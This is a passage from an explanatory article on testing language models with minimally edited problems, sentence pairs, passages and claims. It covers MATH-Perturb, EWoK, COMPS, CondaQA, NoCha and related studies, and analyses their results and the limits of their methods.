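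Other edits mainly test whether a model can read the problem. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 transformations to problems from the AIME, a demanding American school competition. All the models handled changes of wording fairly well, but some open models fell to 0% on text in unusual encodings, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% on average over all the transformations. A model that can't decode a scrambled problem may still solve it in plain text, so these results are weak evidence of its mathematical ability.

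*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) compared rewording with edits that make a problem impossible to answer. The study expanded GSM-Symbolic's 100 source problems into 4,473 tests. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 98% of the originals and scored 96.5% on paraphrases, in a measure that gives more weight to heavier rewording. The four models tested correctly declined to answer 92 to 95% of the time when a problem lacked essential information. But when a problem rested on an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini objected only 7 to 8% of the time, and otherwise usually did the arithmetic and gave a number.

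The prompt asked for a number, which may have discouraged objections, but the models did object to missing information under the same prompt. One language model wrote the tests and another scored these responses, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between results on paraphrases and on impossible premises is very large. Models that are almost unaffected by rewording can still use a familiar calculation when the problem no longer supports it.

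However, models do not always fail when an edit changes the solution. *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026) applies several kinds of edits to school maths problems in Bangla. The best models scored above 85% when the edit replaced numbers or reversed an operation, but most models scored below 80% when it added an operation. The extra operation may explain this difference, rather than the unfamiliar solution.

### How MATH-Perturb works

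Huang and colleagues released MATH-Perturb in February 2025 to test models on hard edits. The best models already solved over 90% of MATH, so the team used only problems from level 5, the hardest level. They recruited 12 PhD students with strong mathematical backgrounds to write two new versions of each problem. The original method had to work on the simple version but fail on the hard one, which also had to require "deeper math understanding and harder problem-solving skills".

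The writers had to change as few words as possible in both versions, and each version needed a different answer from the original, so a model that recited the original answer would fail on both. The writers double-checked their own work, and a second annotator independently checked each answer. The team then reviewed every problem on which o1-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, disagreed with the gold label, though this could not catch a wrong label that matched o1-mini's answer. After the team removed versions that failed the checks, 279 problems remained, each with a simple and a hard version.

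The edited problems stayed very close to the originals. When the team used each hard version as a query to search the 279 originals, its own original almost always came first. The average score was 0.986 for the hard versions and 0.995 for the simple ones, on a scale where 1 means that the original always comes first and 0.5 means that it always comes second.

Most simple edits changed numbers. Hard edits varied more, with some raising the degree of a polynomial, some making a number too large for trial and error, and others removing a symmetry that had made the original problem easy. The team did not let models run code, because a short search program could solve many of the problems.

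The table gives the percentage of problems that each model solved, for eight of the 18 models. The last column shows how many of a model's wrong answers to the hard versions matched the answer to the original problem.

| Model | Original | Simple | Hard | Old answers among hard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.27 | 94.98 | 78.49 | 9 of 60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.47 | 91.04 | 78.14 | 10 of 61 |
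| o1-preview | 87.81 | 87.81 | 72.40 | 5 of 77 |
| GPT-4o | 67.03 | 62.01 | 39.43 | 14 of 169 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.52 | 58.42 | 38.71 | 13 of 171 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 58.78 | 51.61 | 27.24 | 10 of 203 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.56 | 31.54 | 10.04 | 18 of 251 |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.15 | 7.53 | 5.73 | 14 of 263 |

Every model did worse on the hard versions than on the originals. The paper's summary reports drops of 16.49 points for o1-mini and 12.9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, but these figures compare the hard versions with the simple ones. Compared with the originals, o1-mini dropped by 15.78 points and Gemini by 14.33, so the difference between their drops shrinks from about 3.6 points to about 1.5.

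The results also give a range for o1-mini's contrast consistency. The model made 16 errors on the originals, 14 on the simple versions and 60 on the hard ones. Even if no two errors fell in the same set, it got all three versions right in 189 sets, so its consistency is at least 68%. It solved the hard version and at least one easier version in 218 sets, so its consistency can't be higher than 78%.

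Simple edits did expose one clear case of memorisation. Huang and colleagues drew problems from both the public training set and the test set of MATH. MetaMath, a model that specialises in mathematics, solved 32.3% of the original training problems but only 5.2% of the original test problems. On the simple versions, which changed the numbers, it solved 7.3% and 7.8% respectively, so its advantage on the training problems disappeared. For o1-mini, only the hard versions lowered the score.

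### The round-table problem

In one MATH problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random to give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people from ten. Ten of these are consecutive groups, one for each person who could sit in the middle, so the probability is 10/120, or 1/12.

In the hard version, the three people present in a specific order. The task is to find the probability that the first presenter sits next to the second and the second sits next to the third. Order now matters, so there are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possible outcomes. The second presenter must sit between the other two. Any of the ten people can present second, and their two neighbours can present first and third in either order, which gives 20 successful outcomes. The probability is 20/720, or 1/36.

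Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, correctly reasoned that all three must sit together but then gave the original problem's answer of 1/12. It overlooked that the person in the middle must present second. Huang and colleagues ran this problem 20 times. The model got it right ten times, and three of its ten errors came from falling back on the original problem in this way.

The example also shows that a hard edit can meet its definition only loosely. This edit mostly adds a step to the original solution rather than making it fail, because one can still take 1/12 and multiply it by 1/3, the chance that the middle person presents second.

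### Harder mathematics or a misapplied method

Huang and colleagues argue that many of the failures come from a form of memorisation in which a model applies a familiar method without checking whether it still fits. But they asked the annotators to make the hard versions require harder mathematics, so a fall in the score can reflect both misapplied methods and added difficulty. The same confound affected some of the 2020 contrast sets. The simple versions control for small changes in the wording and numbers, but not for difficulty.

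The size of the falls doesn't show whether models were relying on memorised methods or just found the edited problems harder. Models in the middle of the range lost the most: GPT-4o lost 27.6 points and Qwen2.5-Math 7B lost 31.5. Any harder test could produce this pattern, since a strong model can still solve somewhat harder problems and a weak model has little accuracy to lose. o1-mini also lost less on problems from the MATH training set, where memorised methods should be most common, than on problems from the test set (14.6 points against 17.4).

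To separate the explanations, the team read the models' solutions, mainly for problems where a model had solved the original or the simple version but failed the hard one. Some errors were ordinary, such as algebra slips, missing cases or gaps in knowledge. In others, the model assumed that a condition from the original still held, or used the old technique without checking whether it still applied. After inspecting 20 errors, the team estimated that memorisation caused 40% of the errors for o1-mini and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

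Twenty cases give only a rough estimate. If the readers examined 20 errors from each model, the figures correspond to eight cases for o1-mini and five for Claude. The 95% confidence intervals are then about 20 to 60% for o1-mini and about 10 to 50% for Claude, which overlap too much to tell which model had the bigger problem. Deciding why a model went wrong also takes judgment, and the readers' judgments may have been influenced by knowing what they were looking for.

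Even so, the estimate for o1-mini helps show how much of the fall might come from misapplied methods. The model failed the hard version of 56 problems after solving at least one easier version. If memorisation caused 20 to 60% of those failures, it lowered the model's score by about 4 to 12 points, out of a total fall of 15.8. The effect is probably real, but it could account for anywhere from a quarter to three quarters of the fall.

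Counting only the errors that match the original problem's answer gives a smaller figure but requires no judgment. Nine of o1-mini's 60 errors on the hard versions matched the original answer, compared with none of its 14 errors on the simple versions. Some matches may be coincidences, especially when answers are small whole numbers. More often, the count will be too low, because applying the old method to the new conditions can give a new wrong answer.

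Another problem in the set shows how this happens. The original asks for all integers n such that ⌊n²/4⌋ − ⌊n/2⌋² = 2, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to a whole number. The only solution is 5. The hard version changes the denominators from 4 to 9 and from 2 to 3, and asks for only the smallest solution. The new equation has two solutions, 10 and 13, so the answer is 10. In five of 20 attempts, o1-mini gave both solutions, as if the question still asked for all of them. It was right in the other 15.

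Lack of skill can't explain those five errors, since the model had already solved the harder equation. This is the paper's best evidence for the team's interpretation, although it comes from one problem they chose as an illustration. The count of old answers would not include these errors, because "10 and 13" is not the answer to the original problem.

A designer can avoid much of this uncertainty when writing the edits. Changing handshakes to cards makes the familiar formula give the wrong answer but also makes the arithmetic slightly easier, so added difficulty could not explain a failure. The designer can also work out in advance the answer the old method would give to each edited problem, such as 15 for the cards or 1/12 for the round table. A program can then count these answers across the whole set, so nobody has to judge the cause of each error in a sample of 20.

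### Showing the model the original problem

Huang and colleagues also placed the original problem and its solution in the prompt as a worked example. This should help with the simple version, where the same steps work. The example could also provide useful mathematics for the hard version, or it could encourage the model to copy a method that no longer applies.

With the example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 58.4% to 83.2% on the simple versions and from 38.7% to 49.5% on the hard ones. On the hard versions, it solved 57 problems it had previously missed but missed 27 it had previously solved. o1-mini's score on the hard versions did not change, because it solved 24 new problems and missed 24 it had previously solved. Most models gained less than five points on the hard versions.

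Some of the losses that the team attributes to the misleading example would have occurred anyway, because these models sometimes change their answers to the same problem, as the repeated trials on single problems show.

Showing a model the original problem as a worked example seems to do more good than harm. When the example was instead a random problem from the same branch of mathematics, Claude scored 40.9% on the hard versions, 8.6 points lower than with the original. The original was the better example for 14 of the 15 models compared. The exception, MetaMath, solved very few hard versions with either example. A worked example can mislead a model on a particular problem, but these results give no reason to withhold related examples in general.

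### What is known about newer models

No MATH-Perturb scores seem to be available for models released in 2026. The newest models that Huang and colleagues name in their leaderboard notes, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025. AI has improved a lot at mathematics since then, so the scores in the table above are out of date and are not evidence that current models fail in the same way.

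A high score on the original MATH problems does not guarantee success after a hard edit. For example, o1-mini solved 94% of the level-5 originals but only 78% of the hard versions. Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a leaderboard for a selection of MATH problems, had Gemini 3 Pro in first place with 96.4% in January 2026, but that score doesn't show how well the model would do on the hard versions. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have levelled off near the top.

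Results on harder problems are more relevant. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, grades competition problems on a ten-point scale of difficulty, and several models now score above 95% at every level from 2 to 5. The harder mathematics in the edited problems is therefore probably much less of an obstacle than it was. But only a new run can show whether newer models still answer the familiar question instead of the edited one, as o1-mini did with "10 and 13". That run would need some new edits, because the published ones may be in newer models' training data.

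## Testing knowledge: edits that reverse what is plausible or true

A simple way to test a model's knowledge is to edit a true sentence to make it false, then check which version the model assigns a higher probability. This adapts BLiMP's method for testing grammar. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and multiplying the probabilities it gives to each token in a sentence yields the probability of the sentence.

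A model can assign a sentence a high probability just because its words are common. It might rate "The capital of France is Paris" above "The capital of France is Limoges" because people write "Paris" far more often. The same bias could make it rate Sydney above Canberra as the capital of Australia, even if it has learned the correct answer.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, trace the problem to how people produce sentences. A writer starts with a message and puts it into words, with or without a grammatical mistake, so the probability of a sentence depends on how often people express that message as well as on whether the sentence is grammatical. GPT-2 gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", most likely because people usually write about one moon.

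In a good grammar pair, both sentences carry the same message, so a difference in probability comes from the grammar. A true sentence and a false one must carry different messages, so a difference in probability may come from how often people express each message. That frequency is a poor guide to truth, because people rarely write down obvious truths.

### Crossing two contexts with two targets

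EWoK, the test of world knowledge that Ivanova and colleagues released in 2024 and revised in 2025, deals with this by using two contexts and two targets. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns left in the first context (C1) and right in the second (C2). The first target (T1) is "The piano is right of Ali", and the second (T2) is "The piano is left of Ali". T1 is true only in C1, and T2 only in C2.

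A model passes the item if

P(T1 | C1) > P(T1 | C2) and P(T2 | C2) > P(T2 | C1)

where P(T1 | C1) is the probability of the first target after the first context. Each comparison keeps the target the same and changes only the context, so it doesn't matter how common the target's words are. The table shows this with invented probabilities for three models.

| Invented model | Target | After "turns left" | After "turns right" | Condition met? |
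|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers T1 regardless of context | T1 | 0.006 | 0.006 | No |
| | T2 | 0.002 | 0.002 | No |
| Rates any sentence higher after "turns left" | T1 | 0.006 | 0.004 | Yes |
| | T2 | 0.003 | 0.002 | No |
| Takes account of the turn but leans towards T1 | T1 | 0.008 | 0.005 | Yes |
| | T2 | 0.002 | 0.003 | Yes |

The first model would get full credit on a test with only the first context, because it rates the true target three times as high as the false one, but it fails the crossed test. The second model shows why both conditions are necessary, since a context that makes everything more probable automatically satisfies one of them.

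This holds for any numbers. Suppose a model computed the probability of a target as the product of how common the target is, f(T), and a general effect of the context, g(C). The first condition would require g(C1) > g(C2), and the second would require g(C2) > g(C1), so no such model could pass. A model can pass only if the context affects the two targets differently.

The third model passes although it still gives the wrong target a higher probability after "turns right" (0.005 against 0.003), so it would choose the wrong sentence there if it had to choose one. Passing therefore shows that the model's probabilities move in the right direction, which is a weaker result than answering correctly. A model whose probabilities moved at random would also pass about a quarter of the items.

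Crossing still allows one shortcut. If the contexts were "The stove is on" and "The stove is off", and the targets "The pan is hot" and "The pan is cold", a model could pass by associating "on" with "hot" and "off" with "cold". The piano item is better protected, because a model that tends to repeat words from the context will raise the probability of "left" after "turns left", which is the wrong answer.

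### What EWoK found

The 11 domains in EWoK range from social interactions to spatial relations. A program filled EWoK's 880 templates with different people, objects and places to make five versions of the test, with 4,374 items in total. Ivanova and colleagues tested 20 open models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters and collected 12,480 human measurements for comparison.

Every model did worse than people, and results varied widely between domains. The models did best on social interactions and social properties, and worst on physical and spatial relations. Their accuracy also correlated with surface features of the items that barely affected people. This suggests that word statistics still influenced the models' results, despite the crossed design.

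The models may have had spatial concepts and still scored low on the spatial items. To solve the piano item, a model has to know what "left" means and also work out where the piano is after the turn. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't show what the best models of late 2026 can do.

### Properties of real and invented animals

A similar design can test whether a model attributes properties to the right things. *COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) compared the probability of a phrase such as "can fly" after "a robin" and after "a penguin". It tested 22 models on 49,280 such pairs, made from 521 everyday concepts and 3,645 properties. As in EWoK, the scored words are the same in both sentences. However, there is no second property that fits the penguin but not the robin, so a model that rates most phrases higher after "robin" than after "penguin" would still pass.

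Scores depend heavily on how the wrong concept is chosen, and alternatives picked at random mostly test whether a model can distinguish clearly different concepts. For "has striped patterns", the right concept was the zebra, and the wrong ones were a horse (a close relative), a deer (which shares many properties with zebras), a giraffe (often mentioned with zebras) and a bat (chosen at random). The weakest model got 71% of the random pairs right, while the best result on any of the three kinds of similar pair was only 76%. GPT-J, the strongest model, chose the right concept against all four alternatives in 53% of cases.

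Misra and colleagues also tested whether models could extend a category's property to an invented subtype. The table gives the average accuracy of the 22 models on the animal items, where random guessing would give 50%. The example sentences follow the test's templates.

| Version | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | An owl (or ostrich) can fly. | 67.1% |
| Invented subtype | A wug is an owl (or ostrich). Therefore, a wug can fly. | 68.9% |
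| Distractor first | A dax is an ostrich. A wug is an owl. Therefore, a wug (or dax) can fly. | 59.2% |
| Distractor in between | A wug is an owl. A dax is an ostrich. Therefore, a wug (or dax) can fly. | 47.2% |

The second result makes it unlikely that the models had just memorised sentences such as "An owl can fly", since this claim about a wug would not appear in training text. But a model can pass that version just by linking "owl" with "fly". In the last two versions, both birds appear in both sentences, so the model has to track which invented name belongs to which bird.

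Among items where it had passed the plain version, GPT-J got about 24% right when the distractor came in between, which is far below chance. The model tended to give the property to whichever creature the text had mentioned last, rather than guessing. A model that always did this would get every item right with the distractor first and every item wrong with it in between, averaging 50%. It would score zero on a contrast set that required correct answers in both orders.

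A model can also pass the inheritance item without having the fact it depends on. When the models failed the plain item, they still passed the inheritance item, which uses an invented subtype, 41.3% of the time. Together with the averages in the table, this implies that they passed it about 82% of the time when they got the plain item right. Having the fact clearly helps, but a correct answer about the wug is weak evidence that a model has the fact about owls, so the two items are best scored together.

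These models are small by current standards, and nobody tested people on the distractors. The results are more useful for learning which mistakes the design can detect than for judging current models.

He, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *XCOMPS*, extended the pairs to 17 languages and tested one model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model did well when the wrong concept was random, such as a wren instead of a toaster for heating food, and worse when it was similar to the right one, such as a coffee maker. Accuracy also fell in languages with less training data, including Hungarian and Catalan. The team attributes part of the variation to complex word forms, but with only one model it is hard to separate their effect from that of the amount of training data. Translation may also play a part, since GPT-4o wrote the final sentences and the published Spanish and Dutch examples omit the article before "toaster".

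### Comparing probabilities or asking

The tests so far compare probabilities directly. Researchers usually add the logarithms of these probabilities instead of multiplying many tiny numbers. They can also ask the model which sentence is true, or which of two answers is correct. The two methods can give different results for the same model and the same pair.

A sentence's probability depends on its length as well as on how common its words are, because every extra token lowers it. The usual correction is to divide the log-probability by the number of tokens, but this can reduce accuracy. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,444 pairs. Some pairs tested the form that a Ukrainian name takes when the speaker addresses that person, which is often longer than the ordinary form. The models gave the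 correct form the higher probability in only 15.3% of these pairs. Correcting for length raised this to 32.3% but lowered accuracy on subject–verb agreement from 95.1% to 88.6%.

Spelling can also distort tests that compare short answers. Katz (2026) explains in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* that a model may divide its probability between variants such as "Paris" and "PARIS", so that a wrong answer with a single spelling scores higher. Some researchers reject probability comparisons even for testing grammar. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) compares ungrammatical sentences with grammatical ones that are rare or odd in meaning, and concludes that probabilities do not reliably separate the two.

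Asking the model which sentence is correct avoids these problems, but the model has to understand the question. Hu and colleagues argue that asking underestimates what models have learned about grammar, since a model that had never seen the word "grammatical" could not answer a question about it, however good its grammar. The answer can also depend on the order of the sentences. Babarytskyi and colleagues labelled the two sentences A and B, asked which was correct, then swapped them and asked again. Ten of the 19 models picked the same letter both times in more than 95% of pairs, which means they almost always chose the other sentence after the swap. Whether a model had been trained to follow instructions mattered more than its size.

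The team concludes that the prompted scores of such models mainly reflect position. That is true of scores based only on the chosen letter, but the team's score averages the model's log-probabilities over both orders, which cancels a constant preference for one letter. Suppose a preference for A adds 3 to A's margin over B, and knowledge adds 1 to the correct sentence's margin. The correct sentence's margin is then 4 when it is A and −2 when it is B. The model answers "A" both times, but the average margin is 1 in favour of the correct sentence.

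This probably explains a result that the paper presents as misleading. The base version of Gemma 3 12B chose the same sentence in both orders in only 19% of pairs, yet its averaged score was 84.6%. A constant preference for one letter would by itself have produced a score of 50%, so the model had most likely learned a good deal that didn't show in the letters it chose.

Only four models chose the same sentence in both orders often enough to compare the methods. Three showed no significant difference, and the fourth, Gemma 3 4B, did slightly better on probabilities. A Ukrainian-adapted model just below the consistency cut-off did better when asked (98.6%) than on probabilities (88.6%). Asking therefore does not always underestimate a model, so both methods are worth trying where possible.

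Many commercial models have to be tested by prompting, because their developers don't release the probabilities. *CxMP* (2026), a test of how well models understand grammatical constructions, compares length-corrected probabilities for open models but has to prompt GPT-5. It assigns the labels A and B at random, which keeps a preference for one letter from raising the score, but the preference still pulls the score towards 50%. Asking in both orders, and giving credit only when both answers are right, reveals the preference. Prompting also has the advantage of letting current models reason before they answer. A model might work out where Ali's piano ends up this way, and sentence probabilities would miss it.

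### Pairs for particular facts

World knowledge also includes particular facts, such as who wrote a book or when a building opened. A designer can make a statement of such a fact false by changing a name, date or other detail, or by adding "not".

Changing a name works only if the new statement is false. The data for *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) come from 37 types of fact in Wikidata, a public database. The designers chose these types because each subject should have just one correct answer. One fact is that the television personality Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army. The false version replaces the Army with the Marine Corps, which is the correct answer for someone else in the database. Borrowing answers this way keeps the false ones plausible. But one of the 37 types is the language a person speaks, and many people speak more than one, so some "false" statements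 of this type may be true.

Gaps in a source can also produce wrong labels. The volunteers who supplied the properties behind COMPS listed "can breathe" for only 6 of its 152 animals. Treating every missing property as false would have penalized models for associating the other 146 with breathing, so COMPS used a version of the data with the gaps filled in by hand.

The pairs-of-pairs design also works for dates. The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 and the Paris Métro in 1900. A model passes if it gives "1889" a higher probability after the sentence about the tower than after the one about the Métro, and does the reverse for "1900". Each year is right once and wrong once, so a preference for round numbers would not help a model pass.

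Negation needs more care, because adding "not" changes the form of a sentence as well as its truth. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of how models represent truth internally, avoids negation for this reason and makes "The Sun is a star" false by changing "star" to "planet". A test of negation itself needs negated versions of both statements. A model that gives a low probability to any sentence with "not" will correctly rank "The Sun is a star" above "The Sun is not a star", but it will also wrongly rank "The Sun is a planet" above "The Sun is not a planet". *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) includes affirmative and negated statements about cities, medicines and word meanings.

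Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, compared several ways of reading out factual knowledge on a much larger scale. They used 48,680 true and false statements on six topics in eight languages, and tested 12 models of up to 14 billion parameters, each before and after instruction training. One method takes the probability of the statement, and another asks whether it is true. Their own method compares how probable the same statement is after a phrase introducing something true and after a phrase introducing something false:

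E(y) = log P(y | "true" phrase) − log P(y | "false" phrase)

Here y is the statement. Its words are the same in both terms, so their general frequency largely cancels out, much as in EWoK.

Each score below is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would give 50%.

| Method | English | Hindi | Average of eight languages |
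|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the statement | 72.5% | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| Asking whether it is true | 74.4% | 64.0% | 69.4% |
| Same statement after "true" and "false" phrases | 77.8% | 58.1% | 68.9% |

The new method was best in English, but asking was clearly better in Hindi, and the two were about equal overall. Raw probability did worst in all three columns. This is expected because the score compares every true statement with every false one, even when they are about quite different things. The two statements in a minimal pair share most of their words, so word frequency distorts the comparison less.

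The new method's score fell from 73.6% for the original models to 65.2% for instruction-trained models in a chat format. A designer who tests only the chat version of a small model may therefore underestimate its factual knowledge.

### Missing facts, unretrieved facts and misread questions

A model may give a wrong answer to a factual pair because it never learned the fact, failed to retrieve it for that wording, or misread the question.

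The best evidence that a model lacks a fact comes from its training data. *Under the Influence* (2026) counts a fact only if its two entities, such as a person and a birthplace, appear together at least ten times in the model's training text. With fewer mentions, the model had little chance to learn it. This check requires access to the training data, which most developers don't give. *The Trilemma of Truth* uses statements about invented entities, which no model could have learned about. These show how a model responds when it lacks the fact, so a tester can compare its other errors with those responses.

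A tester can check whether a model knows a fact it failed to use by trying to elicit the fact in another way. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* has models complete the start of a sentence and counts a fact as known if the right answer appears within eight tokens. A right answer is good evidence that the model knows the fact, though a common answer may appear by chance. The model may also know the fact but continue the sentence differently, so a failure is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

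Some researchers keep only the pairs that a model already gets right. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) does this separately for each of its four models, starting from 1,208 facts. This makes sense for studying how a model processes facts it has learned, but in a test of knowledge it would remove the failures the test is meant to count.

A model's answers in another language can also show that it knows a fact. Srey and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 4B to bring its ratings of Hindi statements closer to its ratings of their English translations, without telling it which statements were true. On Hindi statements not used in the training, its score rose from 57.0% to 70.5%. The training had not supplied those facts, so the model most likely already knew many of them but had failed to use them in Hindi. Its English score was 87.9%, so more than half of the gap between the two languages remained.

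A misread question is the easiest of the three to check for. The tester can ask about very well-known facts, such as the capital of France, in exactly the same format. A model that fails those too probably has trouble with the format. If it passes, the tester can state the missing fact in the prompt and ask again. A model that now answers correctly can read the question and use the fact, so it originally failed because it didn't have the fact or didn't retrieve it. The stated fact has to be true, since a passage that contradicts what the model has learned tests which of the two it follows.

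## Testing contextual comprehension: edits to a passage or to a claim about it

A test of contextual comprehension should show whether a model's answers come from the passage in the prompt, rather than from knowledge learned in training or clues in the question. The designer can edit the passage and keep the question, keep the passage and edit a claim about it, or edit the passage so that it contradicts what the model learned in training.

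### Editing the passage and keeping the question

Some edits in the 2020 contrast set for DROP changed the passage. Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović (2022) used passage edits on a much larger scale in *CONDAQA* to test how models handle negation. They took 1,289 passages from Wikipedia, each with a negation cue (a word, phrase or part of a word that negates something, such as "not", "in the absence of" or the "il-" in "illegal").

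Crowd workers rewrote each passage in three ways. A paraphrase edit keeps the meaning of the negated statement, a scope edit changes what the negation applies to, and an affirmative edit reverses the statement. The workers also adjusted the rest of the passage to keep it consistent where needed. They then wrote at least three questions per passage and answered each one for the original and all three rewrites.

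One passage describes a ban on alcohol during the 2020 coronavirus outbreak. In the table, the original and the scope edit are shortened from the dataset. The question and the other two edits are invented to complete the set.

| Version | Passage | Could someone legally take wine to a friend's house? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Alcohol sales, and even carrying alcohol outside the home, became illegal. | No |
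| Paraphrase edit | The authorities banned alcohol sales, and even carrying alcohol outside the home. | No |
| Scope edit | Alcohol sales became illegal, but carrying alcohol outside the home remained legal. | Yes |
| Affirmative edit | Alcohol sales, and carrying alcohol outside the home, remained legal. | Yes |

A model that ignored the edits would answer "No" every time and fail the set. The question is the same throughout, so the model can't use its wording to tell the versions apart.

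CondaQA has 14,182 questions. The scope edits changed the answer to 70.6% of them, and the affirmative edits changed the answer to 77.7%. Cases where the answer stayed the same serve as controls.

The best model in 2022, UnifiedQA-v2-3B, answered 73.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 91.5% for people. Its contrast consistency (called group consistency in the paper) was 42.2%, compared with 81% for people. Later papers give figures for each type of edit. The UnifiedQA figures below come from *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (Rezaei and Blanco, 2025), and the others come from *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026). The last two columns show how often a model answered correctly for both the original and the edited passage.

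| Model | Accuracy | All versions right | Original and paraphrase | Original and scope edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA-v2-3B | 73.3% | 42.2% | 72.8% | 55.7% |
| RoBERTa-large with extra training on negation | 68.0% | 33.4% | 66.0% | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.9% | 14.8% | 62.5% | 30.1% |

The scope column mixes questions whose answer changed with questions whose answer didn't. We can roughly separate them by assuming that a model does as well on the 29.4% of scope edits that left the answer unchanged as it does on paraphrases. Those questions would then contribute about 18 of Llama's 30.1 points (0.294 × 62.5). The other 12 would come from the 70.6% of questions whose answer changed, so Llama would have gotten both versions right on only about 17% of them. The same calculation gives about 49% for UnifiedQA and 38% for RoBERTa.

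Random guessing on yes/no questions would pass 25% of the pairs with changed answers. Llama passed only 17%, as you would expect if it often gave the same answer to both versions. The comparison with the other two models is not quite fair, since they were trained on CondaQA questions and Llama was not.

A model can understand the negation in a CondaQA passage and still answer the question wrong. Ravichander and colleagues told the workers to ask what the negated statement implies, so many questions also require everyday knowledge. One passage says that unprocessed palm oil is deep red because it contains a lot of carotene. The question is whether a shopper who wants carotene should choose palm oil by its colour. A model could understand "unprocessed" and still not infer that the colour indicates how much carotene the oil contains. The paraphrase is a control here too, since a model that answers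 correctly for both the paraphrase and the original has probably made the necessary inference.

All three models in the table are small, so their scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. A July 2026 study of logic questions, *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, suggests that complicated negation can still cause errors in much stronger models. GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86.6% of 350 families of reworded questions. It reached 100% in two of the seven categories but only 50% on nested negation, where one negation falls inside another. The categories are equal in size, so nested negation accounts for about 25 of the model's 47 failures. These are short logic problems, though, and a model may handle the negation found in ordinary passages better.

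### Editing a claim about a novel

Editing a passage becomes impractical when the text is a whole novel, because a change to one event may require changes in many later chapters. Writing one true and one false claim about the unedited book is easier. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) does this for 67 novels, averaging about 98,500 words, in a test called NoCha. All but four of the books came out in 2023 or 2024, so the models were unlikely to have learned their plots in training.

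The team recruited 23 people who had already read the books. They wrote pairs of claims, one true and one false, about the same event or character, so that anyone who could confirm the true claim could also reject the false one. About 30% of the 1,001 pairs include one claim written by a language model. The model being tested receives the whole book and a single claim, explains its reasoning, and answers "true" or "false". It gets credit only if it judges both claims in a pair correctly, so random guessing would score 25%.

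The official page for NoCha gives a pair from the novel *The Tainted Cup*. In the true claim, a character called Nusis can't work out what type of portal a "reagents key" opens, despite her skills. In the false claim, she uses her skills to work it out. The reader who wrote the pair explains that the object is a cure for poisoning, not a key. To see why Nusis fails, a reader has to connect her attempt with what the book reveals about the object.

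This pair also shows a risk in editing claims. Both claims mention a portal that the key opens, but no such portal exists. Under the prompt's instructions, the answer is "false" if any part of a statement is false, so a very literal model could reject the true claim because it understood the book. Anything the two claims share should therefore be true.

The table shows results for the six commercial models in the 2024 study. Some books were too long for some models, and the Gemini models refused to answer in about half of cases, so the last column gives scores on the 354 pairs that all six models judged.

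| Model | All pairs attempted | Shared pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 58.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 49.4% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48.1% | 48.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.0% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.2% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 34.2% | 35.0% |

None of the five open models did better than random guessing.

People found the task much easier. The team asked new readers of six of the books to judge 152 claims, and they agreed with the original label on 148 (97.4%). That score is for single claims, whereas the models were scored on pairs. If the 152 claims formed 76 pairs, the readers got 72 to 74 pairs (95 to 97%) entirely right, depending on how many of the four disagreements were in the same pair. This is still far above GPT-4o's score.

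For 121 pairs from eight books, Karpinska and colleagues also had readers note whether judging the claims required one or two sentences, a longer passage, or evidence from across the book. The models averaged 59.8% on the sentence-level pairs and 41.6% on the whole-book pairs. Only 15 pairs were sentence-level and 58 were whole-book, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger than 18 points.

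Another experiment tested GPT-4o on all 1,001 pairs, replacing the whole book with excerpts of about 285 words that a keyword search selected for each claim. The model scored 28.2% with five excerpts, barely above guessing, and 49.7% with 50. On the pairs tested both ways, it scored 51.0% with 50 excerpts and 58.2% with the full text. The keyword search may have missed some important passages, but the results fit the readers' judgment that checking most claims takes more than a sentence or two of the book.

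The models' explanations were often wrong even when their labels were right, so the number of correct labels overstates how well the models understood the books. Asking for explanations lets a tester find these cases, but someone who knows the book has to read the explanations.

### Newer tests with stories

The NoCha scores above are from 2024 and are out of date. *PRELUDE* (2025), another test based on books, reports that language models have "largely conquered" the public part of NoCha, which consists of classic novels that are out of copyright. Models have probably seen these books in training, along with summaries and essays about them, so success there doesn't show that a model could do the same with a new novel.

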